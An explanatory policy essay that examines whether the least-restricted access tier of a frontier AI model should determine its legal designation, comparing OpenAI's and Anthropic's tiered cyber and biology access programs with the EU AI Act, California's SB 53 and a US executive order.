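# Whether the least-restricted access tier should set an AI model's regulatory designation

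## What are access tiers, and what does a regulatory designation do?

An access tier is a version of an AI model, with its own safeguards and tools, that a developer offers to a defined group of users on defined terms. During 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began offering their strongest models this way. Each has a public tier, which anyone can sign up for, and less restricted tiers for people it has vetted, mostly computer security professionals but also some biologists. A trusted access program is a scheme that gives vetted people or organizations a less restricted version.

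The programs exist because much of what these models can do is dual use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the company's program in February, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may mean to patch the code or to break into it. Blocking every such request would keep a hospital's security team from using the model to find holes in its own software, but answering every one would help criminals find the same holes, so the developer checks who is asking.

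A regulator deciding whether a model belongs in a legal category for dangerous models has to judge a particular version of it. The public version may refuse to write an attack program that the version for vetted users, running on the same trained network, writes in full. One option is to let the least-restricted version set the category for all of them. Whether that is a good rule depends largely on how the versions differ, and the differences are less orderly than the word "tier" suggests.

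### The trained model and the version people use

Training a language model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The weights are stored in a file that people who use ChatGPT or Claude never receive. Users send text to a server, which runs the weights inside a larger system of filters, tools, logs and account rules. A deployed version is that whole system as it is provided to one group of users.

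*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three components: which aspects of a model a developer shares (its weights, its outputs, its training data), what style of use the developer permits (sampling answers, inspecting the internals, fine-tuning), and which group of people gets it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the group and the safeguards applied to it. No one outside the companies gets the weights, and nearly everyone gets the same style of access, which is to send requests and read answers.

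Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are built into the model's weights through refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further until it declines certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest cyber model in February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. Because refusal training changes the weights, a developer who wants a version without those refusals has to train the model again.

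A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model's weights, that detects dangerous requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. The developer can turn it off for individual customers without changing the main model, and can change its rules after release. Anthropic gives one of its biology classifiers a written "constitution", a collection of rules about what to block and what to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company started with a very broad version and rewrote it over several weeks to exempt benign uses.

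Monitoring is slower, so it may not stop the first dangerous answer, but it can stop later ones. The company keeps records of what users do, looks for patterns that no single request would reveal, and bans accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic for its strongest class of models, partly to catch attacks that a user spreads over many requests. It later made exceptions for some business customers.

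All of these measures have to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behavior at once. The safeguards are meant to prevent uplift, which is the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a model beyond what other available tools give. A model that repeats what any search engine returns gives no uplift, even if the text is alarming.

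### What a designation does

A designation is a legal or official decision that puts a model in a category that carries duties or restrictions. The test for entering the category might be the computing power used in training, a score on a measure of dangerous skill, or an official's judgment. The developer may then have to file reports, guard the weights against theft, or keep the model from certain customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* records that the company had to restrict customer access in June 2026 under a US export control directive, three days after a release.

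These consequences apply to different things, which causes much of the dispute over tiers. A duty to guard the weights applies to the file that stores them, which is the same whatever filters the company puts around it. A thief who copied that file would have both the least-restricted version and the public version. A duty to keep ordinary users from obtaining attack code applies to the deployed version, so an inspector could check compliance only with the filters running.

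Developers also classify their own models by risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports separate assessments of a general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and of the cybersecurity variant built on it. Both were rated High, below Critical. These ratings are company decisions with no legal force, so they are not designations, but they show that a developer can assess two versions separately and still put them in the same category. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access.

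### The same weights with the classifiers lifted

The clearest example of two access tiers is a pair of Anthropic models released on June 9, 2026, that share the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The first Mythos users were the members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had, since April, given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions a test that shows why. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for an already disclosed hole in the core of Windows.

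Classifiers keep Fable's users from using that ability. They detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead of Fable, and the user is notified of the switch. The classifiers were deliberately broad for biology and chemistry at launch, so most requests in those fields went to Opus.

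The gap between Fable and Mythos is close to nothing for most people but very wide for a few. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably had no reason to mention a virus or an exploit, so it is a poor guide to the experience of people who work in the guarded fields. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

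The fallback also complicates testing the public tier. A regulator who put hacking problems to Fable 5 with its safeguards running would largely have been measuring Opus 4.8. The safeguards appear to affect ordinary benchmarks too. In September Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Because the weights are identical, the five-point gap presumably comes from safeguards being triggered during the test.

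The line between the tiers also changes over time. Fable 5 blocked most cyber work. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, but requests to write exploits for them or to do penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into a system) still go to an Opus model. Anthropic estimated that programmers would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anyone who assessed the public tier in June would have had to reassess it in September, partly because the filters had changed, separately from any change in the weights.

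### A variant trained to refuse less

OpenAI's program began in February 2026 with identity checks and fewer interruptions on existing models, plus more permissive models for a small invited group. In April the company released GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 fine-tuned (trained further for a narrow purpose) to refuse legitimate security work less often. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three access levels that existed that spring with an example. When a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in a popular web framework, GPT‑5.5 with its standard safeguards declines and may offer tools for detecting the flaw. The same model under Trusted Access writes the exploit. When the user then asks to run it against a live web address, the Trusted Access version also declines and offers to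 help check systems the user owns. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber builds the attack, tries it on a local test server and breaks in.

In August, when OpenAI renamed its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, it published a rare measurement of how much of the difference between tiers comes from system-level filters and how much from training. Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, without those filters. Red adds GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further. OpenAI counted how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login.

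| Version | Share of advanced cyber requests it completes |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters moved the figure by half a point, while further training moved it by 93. Nearly all of the resistance to these requests was therefore in the weights, and a regulator who tested "the model with its classifiers off" would have missed almost everything that the Red tier permits. This doesn't show that Blue changes little in general, because OpenAI picked requests well beyond the defensive work that Blue is for. The figure also measures only whether a model responds, not whether the attack works.

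Anthropic's Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so a regulator can go from one to the other by changing settings. OpenAI's cyber models, however, have their own weights. A statute would have to settle whether GPT‑5.6‑Cyber is "the same model" as GPT‑5.6 Sol, and there seems to be no natural answer, because OpenAI built one from the other but they are two files.

### Added skills and tools

A vetted tier can also do things that the public tier does badly or not at all. GPT‑5.4‑Cyber could reverse-engineer binaries, analyzing a finished program for flaws or malicious behavior without seeing its source code. OpenAI said that it had trained the first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that an update in June, weeks later, made it both more permissive and more capable,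 with a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT‑5.5. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws.

The least-restricted version of a model is not always the most capable. In ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's tests, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was better than the general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, at turning known flaws into working exploits. In ExploitBench, a harder test, Sol with Blue access did better under the standard step limit. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI thinks is because the cyber variant sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. Because willingness to comply is separate from skill, a regulator who wants an upper bound on what a family of models can do may have to test more than the most compliant one.

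### A version for governments

A developer can build a version of a model only for a government, with its own training, hosting or terms. This creates the largest possible gap between tiers, since the public may not learn what the version can do. The cyber programs of 2026 worked differently, at least at the start. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the matter as saying that government applicants for GPT‑5.4‑Cyber went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI gave the same model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI models, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic accepts government red teams (groups that attack their own side's systems to find weak points) in the same tier as private ones. A government tier may therefore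 use the same software as other tiers and differ only in its contract.

### What the two companies offer now

By December 2026 both companies had adopted several tiers for cybersecurity and a separate channel for biology. The table draws on OpenAI for the Daybreak tiers, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the source for the current public model and the route to Mythos for life scientists.

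| Tier | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | General users | Mainline models with standard safeguards; no cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some mainline models, such as GPT‑6 Sol; standard safeguards on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on Astra too; GPT‑5.6 Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber with a further approval |
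| OpenAI, life sciences program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version for life science research |
| Anthropic, public | General users | Fable 5.2 with strong cyber and biology safeguards |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Approved individuals and organizations | Mythos for incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Approved organizations, up to 75 users each | Mythos for penetration testing and exploit development |
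| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Approved organizations, up to 25 users each | Mythos for attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic, life sciences program | Approved life science professionals | Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional research |

"Mythos" no longer names a single tier. In June it meant Fable without the cyber safeguards, for Glasswing members. It is now one model with at least four settings, so an official who wrote "Mythos" into an order would have to specify which setting it covered. None of the settings in the table removes every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every cyber tier, and OpenAI says that Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or all refusals.

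Under OpenAI's tiers, the safeguards depend on the request and the model as well as the customer. An approved customer gets standard safeguards unless they switch Daybreak on. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals from GPT‑6 Sol but standard safeguards on the later GPT‑6.2 Sol, so the older model may refuse them less often.

Some users benefit from a less restricted model without being able to talk to it. Since August, Anthropic has run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product for business customers that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that a user who can only receive a patch or an alert poses much less risk. OpenAI has a similar scheme. According to its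 *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms use Blue or Red on behalf of clients and do not pass access on to them. It is unclear whether those clients count as users of the least-restricted tier. If a tier is a version offered to a group on defined terms, the scanning product looks like a tier of its own, with a powerful model but very limited access to it.

### Why the tiers are not a ladder

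Within one field, access tiers can be roughly ranked from the public at the bottom to the most trusted customers at the top. In cyber, for example, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access permit increasingly dangerous work. Tiers from different fields don't fit into a single ranking.

Anthropic's plan at the June launch shows that access tiers cannot always be ranked from most to least restricted. Glasswing members would get the model with its cyber safeguards lifted but its biology safeguards in place. A small number of life scientists would get it with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place. Both vetted tiers are less restricted than the public tier, which has all of these safeguards, but they cannot be ranked against each other because each keeps safeguards that the other lifts. The tiers therefore form what mathematicians call a partial order.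 The same is true under Anthropic's current programs, since the cyber program changes only cyber safeguards and the life sciences program leaves all safeguards outside its own field in place.

The least-restricted tier therefore has to mean the tier whose users meet the fewest refusals and blocks *in a given area of risk*. For hacking, that is currently Specialized Access at Anthropic and Daybreak Red, with approval for GPT‑6 Cyber, at OpenAI. For biology, it is the life sciences program at either company. A regulator who wants a single verdict on the whole model could combine the worst results from each area. That may be a sensible precaution, but the composite would describe a version with both kinds of safeguard lifted, which neither of Anthropic's programs provides. It would therefore overstate what any one customer can do in an attack that requires both hacking and virology, though not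 in an attack that requires only one of them.

### Two meanings of "most open"

People sometimes ask whether the "most open" version of a model should decide its regulatory designation. That can mean the version with the fewest refusals or the version with the most users, and for tiered models these are different versions. In June 2026, Mythos 5 had the fewest refusals, at least for hacking, while Fable 5 had the most users. If a statute used the phrase, two officials could send different models for testing.

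Kembery and colleagues criticize a related confusion over the label "open-source", which people have applied to many different kinds of access. They also warn against the usual fix, a single spectrum from closed to open, because it implies that a model's uses increase steadily with openness. When anyone can download a model's weights, the most widely available version is also the least restricted, since any user can run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Fable and Mythos can't be downloaded this way, so it is safer to use "public tier" for the version with the most users and "least-restricted tier" for the version with the fewest refusals in a given field.

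### Three candidate rules

Under the least-restricted-tier rule, a regulator designates a model by what its least-restricted counted tier can do. The count may leave out access for some groups, such as the developer's own staff or government testers. For the June pair, the regulator would test Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted and apply the resulting category to Fable 5 as well.

Under the public-tier rule, the regulator designates the model by what its public tier can do with safeguards working. The regulator tests Fable 5 as ordinary customers use it, including the fallback to Opus 4.8. The result also determines the designation of Mythos 5, even though only vetted defenders can use Mythos 5.

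A split designation places one set of duties on the underlying model and further conditions on each tier, instead of letting one version determine the designation for all of them. For example, Anthropic would have a single duty to protect the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share. It would also have to show that the classifiers hold up for Fable 5 and that it carefully vets who can use Mythos 5.

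## Which version of a model do existing laws and orders look at?

Most existing rules classify a model by the computing power used to train it or by what the underlying model can do. Suppose a company in California trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It sells a public tier that refuses to write exploits and gives thirty vetted security firms a tier that writes them. Most rules would barely distinguish between the two tiers when classifying the model, because adding a filter changes neither the computing power used in training nor the underlying model's capabilities. The tiers start to matter later, when a lawyer has to determine whether the company has released the model and what duties follow.

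### The European threshold

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this. Its AI Act classes the strongest models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The company behind such a model (the "provider") must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training the example model used thirty times that number.

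A count of training operations doesn't distinguish between the tiers. A classifier sits outside the model and adds nothing to the count. Fine-tuning the model to refuse less raises the count slightly and can't lower it. The count is also a crude measure of danger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act, concede that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission uses it anyway because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

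They can also estimate it early. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The guidelines tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. The company in the example might therefore have to notify the Commission months before deciding whether to have a vetted tier.

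### Why safeguards don't get a model out of the class

Article 52 lets a provider contest the classification by arguing that, "exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". A company with a heavily guarded public tier might hope to use this clause, since its ordinary customers can't get an exploit out of the model.

The European Commission rejects that argument in its guidelines. A provider may try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, for example with benchmark results, but bears the burden of proof. If the model has those capabilities, safeguards that the provider has built or plans to build are "not suitable grounds" for leaving it out of the class. The provider can still count those safeguards toward its separate duty to reduce the risks.

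The guidelines do not distinguish safeguards inside the weights from safeguards around them. Refusal training is meant to mitigate risk, and the Commission's wording covers mitigations of any kind, though a provider could argue that the training changes the model itself and is therefore one of its "specific characteristics". Leaving virology papers out of the training data seems different. A model that never learned the material may really lack the capability, and the Commission asks providers who contest the presumption to describe how they curated their data. I would not rely heavily on this distinction, though, because general skill can make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

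It is less clear which version the provider should test when it submits benchmark results, because the guidelines contain no instruction to turn safeguards off first. Safeguards can lower scores, as Fable 5's fallback to Opus would have done on cyber tests. However, submitting the lower scores would indirectly reintroduce the excluded argument, and the Commission can weigh other evidence of capability as well as the provider's figures.

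The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed "those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not treat that threshold as fixed. If the most advanced capabilities are recorded in a vetted tier, they could raise the threshold for everyone else, but the guidelines do not settle whether scores from a restricted version count.

A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission considers the argument. Even after the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Opening a far more permissive tier might well be such a change if the provider had relied on scores from a guarded version.

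The EU test is therefore stricter in one respect than the least-restricted-tier rule. The company could escape the category under that rule by closing its vetted tier and offering only the guarded one. The model would stay in the category under the EU test, because safeguards do not count even when every user has them.

### Fine-tuned variants as one model

Under the European Commission's approach, OpenAI's cyber variants would not be separate models in law, even though they have their own weights. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main phase of training that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models".

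On this reading, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and GPT‑5.6 Sol are one model if both descend from the same pre-training run. The same is true of two versions that differ in how much refusal training they received. A company therefore cannot have the Commission judge its public variant alone, or judge its permissive variant alone as a small, specialized product with a few dozen customers.

The provider must continuously assess and mitigate each model's systemic risk throughout its lifecycle, so the same assessment covers the vetted and public tiers. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models. If the list follows the guidelines' definition, Fable and Mythos of the same generation belong under one entry.

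The Commission is more lenient when someone other than the provider modifies a model. A customer who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant, which the Commission takes to mean, roughly, that it used more than a third of the original training compute. A security firm that trained away some refusals would use far less. If the firm did the training through the developer's interface and never held the weights, it might not even count as the one who modified the model, because the Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who did.

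Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on these guidelines. A provider that treats its tiers as separate models is therefore taking a considerable risk.

### Where the number of users counts

The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, and that decision does take account of who uses the model. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission must consider. Most of the list concerns the model: its size, training data, training compute, inputs and outputs, benchmark results and autonomy. The Commission must also consider the tools the model can use, which may differ by tier.

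The last two items on the list are about reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users. A recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows future thresholds to take account of how a provider places a model on the market or how many people the model may affect.

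In a tiered model, the vetted tier shows the most capability, at least in its own field, and the public tier has nearly all the users. Since the Commission treats them as one model, it could take its evidence of capability from the vetted tier and its evidence of reach from the public tier. I think this is defensible for some risks, though it might look like double counting, because if the safeguards fail, the public tier's many users get something close to the vetted tier's abilities. The size of the public tier has little bearing on a risk that only the vetted users can create.

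Annex XIII matters mainly for models below the compute threshold. The example company's model is already in the class at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and having only thirty customers would not remove it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

### Are thirty customers a market?

A company has a provider's duties only if it places a model on the EU market. Restricted access could make a difference here, because a company that gives access only to thirty vetted firms might say that it hasn't placed the model on the market yet.

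The Act defines placing on the market as the first time a provider makes a model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the provider charges nothing. The European Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, access through a cloud service, and a copy on a customer's own servers. None of these examples depends on a minimum number of customers or on public sign-up. Supplying a model in the EU to thirty vetted firms, or to only one, would therefore seem to be enough.

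So geography matters more than exclusivity. The developer has a much better argument if all thirty firms are American and use the model only in the United States. Even then, if one of them built the model into a product and sold that product in Europe, the Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the developer as its provider, unless the developer had clearly excluded distribution and use there. If it had, the American firm would be the provider instead.

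The Commission's list of examples also includes a model that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. There is a separate dispute over whether the Act covers models that never leave their developer. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this an open question, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) revisited it after the summer's security incidents.

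### How the argument went for Claude Mythos Preview

Europe faced these questions in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations that Anthropic did not name. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. POLITICO contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in the EU. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it directly.

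Hardly anyone doubted which category Mythos belonged in. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw little realistic doubt that it would be a model with systemic risk, and noted that the Act's recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities. The dispute was over whether the EU had any authority over a model that Anthropic had not released in Europe.

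Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who had worked on drafting the Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because the model wasn't on the market. If it were, she said, Anthropic would have binding obligations. The Decoder replied by citing the guidelines' example of internal use. That example seems a weak basis for jurisdiction here. Glasswing members such as Apple and Microsoft were already selling products in Europe before Mythos existed, so it is hard to call a new bug-finding tool essential to providing them.

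CMS considered another clause, under which the Act applies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The firm was unsure whether this would cover a model that was unavailable to European users but was used to hack European systems. The clause also refers to AI systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to models. If Anthropic needed an exemption, CMS added, it could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption would be hard to apply to the parts of Glasswing in which companies were using Mythos to secure software that people already relied on.

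Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, was more optimistic about the Act's reach. He argued that because the Act covers risks across a model's whole lifecycle, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could gain some oversight before release if the developer planned to enter the EU market. Jurisdiction would then depend on the developer's plans, which a regulator may have trouble proving. Farrell also noted that the Act has no system for authorizing such models in advance, and he proposed adding one.

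The Commission's position relied partly on a voluntary promise, Anthropic's commitment to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that this commitment created a duty to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). At the same briefing, the Commission said that Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in the EU. Regnier's reading goes further than Caroli's, but companies sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, so the code probably couldn't bind them for a model that the Act doesn't cover.

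At a European Parliament hearing on May 6, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli was more cautious. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli said Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU once the enforcement powers began in August. She hoped Anthropic would take all the code's precautions before any release of Mythos to the general public. Her office had talked with the company but had not gotten access. Regnier said the Commission would make sure to get access after August "if needed".

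Sioli also described those powers to the members of parliament, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. From August 2 the Commission could request information and access models to evaluate them. It could fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in Europe. The Commission could not yet use these powers in April, so it could not back its requests with fines.

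Two developments in June weakened the argument that Mythos was outside Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. Anthropic was then arguably supplying the model in the EU, whether or not it charged for it, though it is debatable whether giving it to a public agency for defensive testing is a commercial activity. Then Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the same weights. Under the Commission's definition of a model, selling the public tier in Europe places the shared model on the EU market, and the vetted tier is part of that model even if no European firm can use it.

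This route to jurisdiction depends on the public tier being available in Europe, and outsiders may have trouble finding out exactly which versions are. Cornelißen (2026), citing the German outlet heise, reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined in September to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. The Commission's powers were in force by then. Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

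### Staged access in the European code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets out more detailed duties for providers of systemic-risk models. It treats tiers as a way to control risk. Its examples of safety measures include staging access to a model, for instance by letting only vetted users reach it at first and widening access as evidence comes in. The same list includes filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse.

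Pistillo quotes the code's requirement that companies go ahead with "the making available on the market, and/or the use of the model" only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. A company that stages its access must therefore decide that the risk from the first, vetted stage is acceptable. Signatories also write a Model Report for the AI Office, which must describe how the model has been used and how they expect it to be used, so it would be hard to leave a tier for exploit development out of an honest report.

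The EU therefore gives the example company's model one classification, but the access tiers affect what the company must do. This is already close to a split designation, though under the code the company designs the conditions for each tier.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses computing power to define a frontier model. The threshold is more than 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure, and the developer's later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The example company is over that threshold too. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Neither threshold depends on who can use the model or which requests it refuses.

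Access tiers become relevant under California's definition of "deploy." A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The statute excludes providing the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model itself. The definition does not require a public release or a minimum number of recipients.

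Giving the model to thirty security firms that use it to find flaws in their clients' software is therefore deployment. This is true even if the company calls the tier a "preview" and collects feedback from it, because the classification depends on the primary purpose of the access, and these firms mainly want to fix software. Project Glasswing looks like deployment for the same reason. Giving access to a laboratory that measures the model's hacking ability and reports back does not look like deployment.

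California requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. EU law treats a fine-tuned cyber variant as a later stage in the life of the same model, but California law might treat it as a substantially modified version that needs its own report. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber would be a strong candidate, since it refuses far less than Sol. Mythos 5 is harder to place, because Anthropic changed only the safeguards around the weights and the statute has no precise test for what is substantial.

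SB 53 requires less than the EU does. According to CMS, developers must identify and manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a model that has such risks. They must consider their assessments and the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to release it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which CMS considers hardly a major disincentive. The law also extends beyond both tiers, because large developers must assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this provision with the EU Act, which doesn't expressly address internal use.

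New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also starts with computing power. Hochul and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so the company's lawyers could expect broadly similar answers in New York.

### The American executive order

The federal government took a different approach on June 2, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" without using a compute threshold. It told officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model falls into the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

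The benchmarks measure only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify on those grounds. Officials therefore need to consider only the company's cyber tiers and don't have to rank tiers from different fields. A permissive biology tier has no effect on the designation.

The order does not specify whether the NSA should test with safeguards on or off. A test of "capabilities" would naturally run with them off, since an evaluator who receives only refusals learns little about what the model can do. The order also lets developers ask about models "under development", which may not have any tiers yet. But it is an inference that the NSA tests without safeguards, and outsiders can't check it because the benchmarks are classified.

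The timing is more explicit. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first of these partners. If the example company planned to open its vetted tier on September 1, the government's access could begin as early as August 2, even if the public tier opened months later.

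The review is therefore tied to the vetted release, which comes first in a staged launch. This timing suits concerns about what the weights can do in anyone's hands, but it is poorly suited to concerns that ordinary users will get past the public safeguards, since those may not exist yet when the government reviews the model. The order sets no second review for the public launch or for later changes, such as Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities.

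Designation under the order brings no binding restrictions. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a developer can decline to take part. Designation may also help a model spread. The order tells the government to work with developers in choosing the trusted partners who get early access, and to make it easier for state agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate. A hospital might get access to a less restricted model partly because the NSA had found it dangerous. The June export controls on Fable and Mythos were a separate, mandatory measure.

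### The unpublished August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They presented it to companies at the White House in early August but did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks.

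The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government's review therefore covers only models whose developers can keep a vetted version separate from a public one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that this would leave out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the order. A nearly finished public version has its refusal training and perhaps its classifiers in place, so reviewers who received only that version would see something like the public tier. If vetted partners were already using a more permissive version, the review would also come after their access began. A company could follow both the order and the officials' advice only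 if it finished its model, showed it to the government and then opened both tiers, or if it submitted final weights with the safeguards removed.

During the 30 days, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These requirements suggest concern about the weights as well as any customer's version. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers did not know whether it covered their models.

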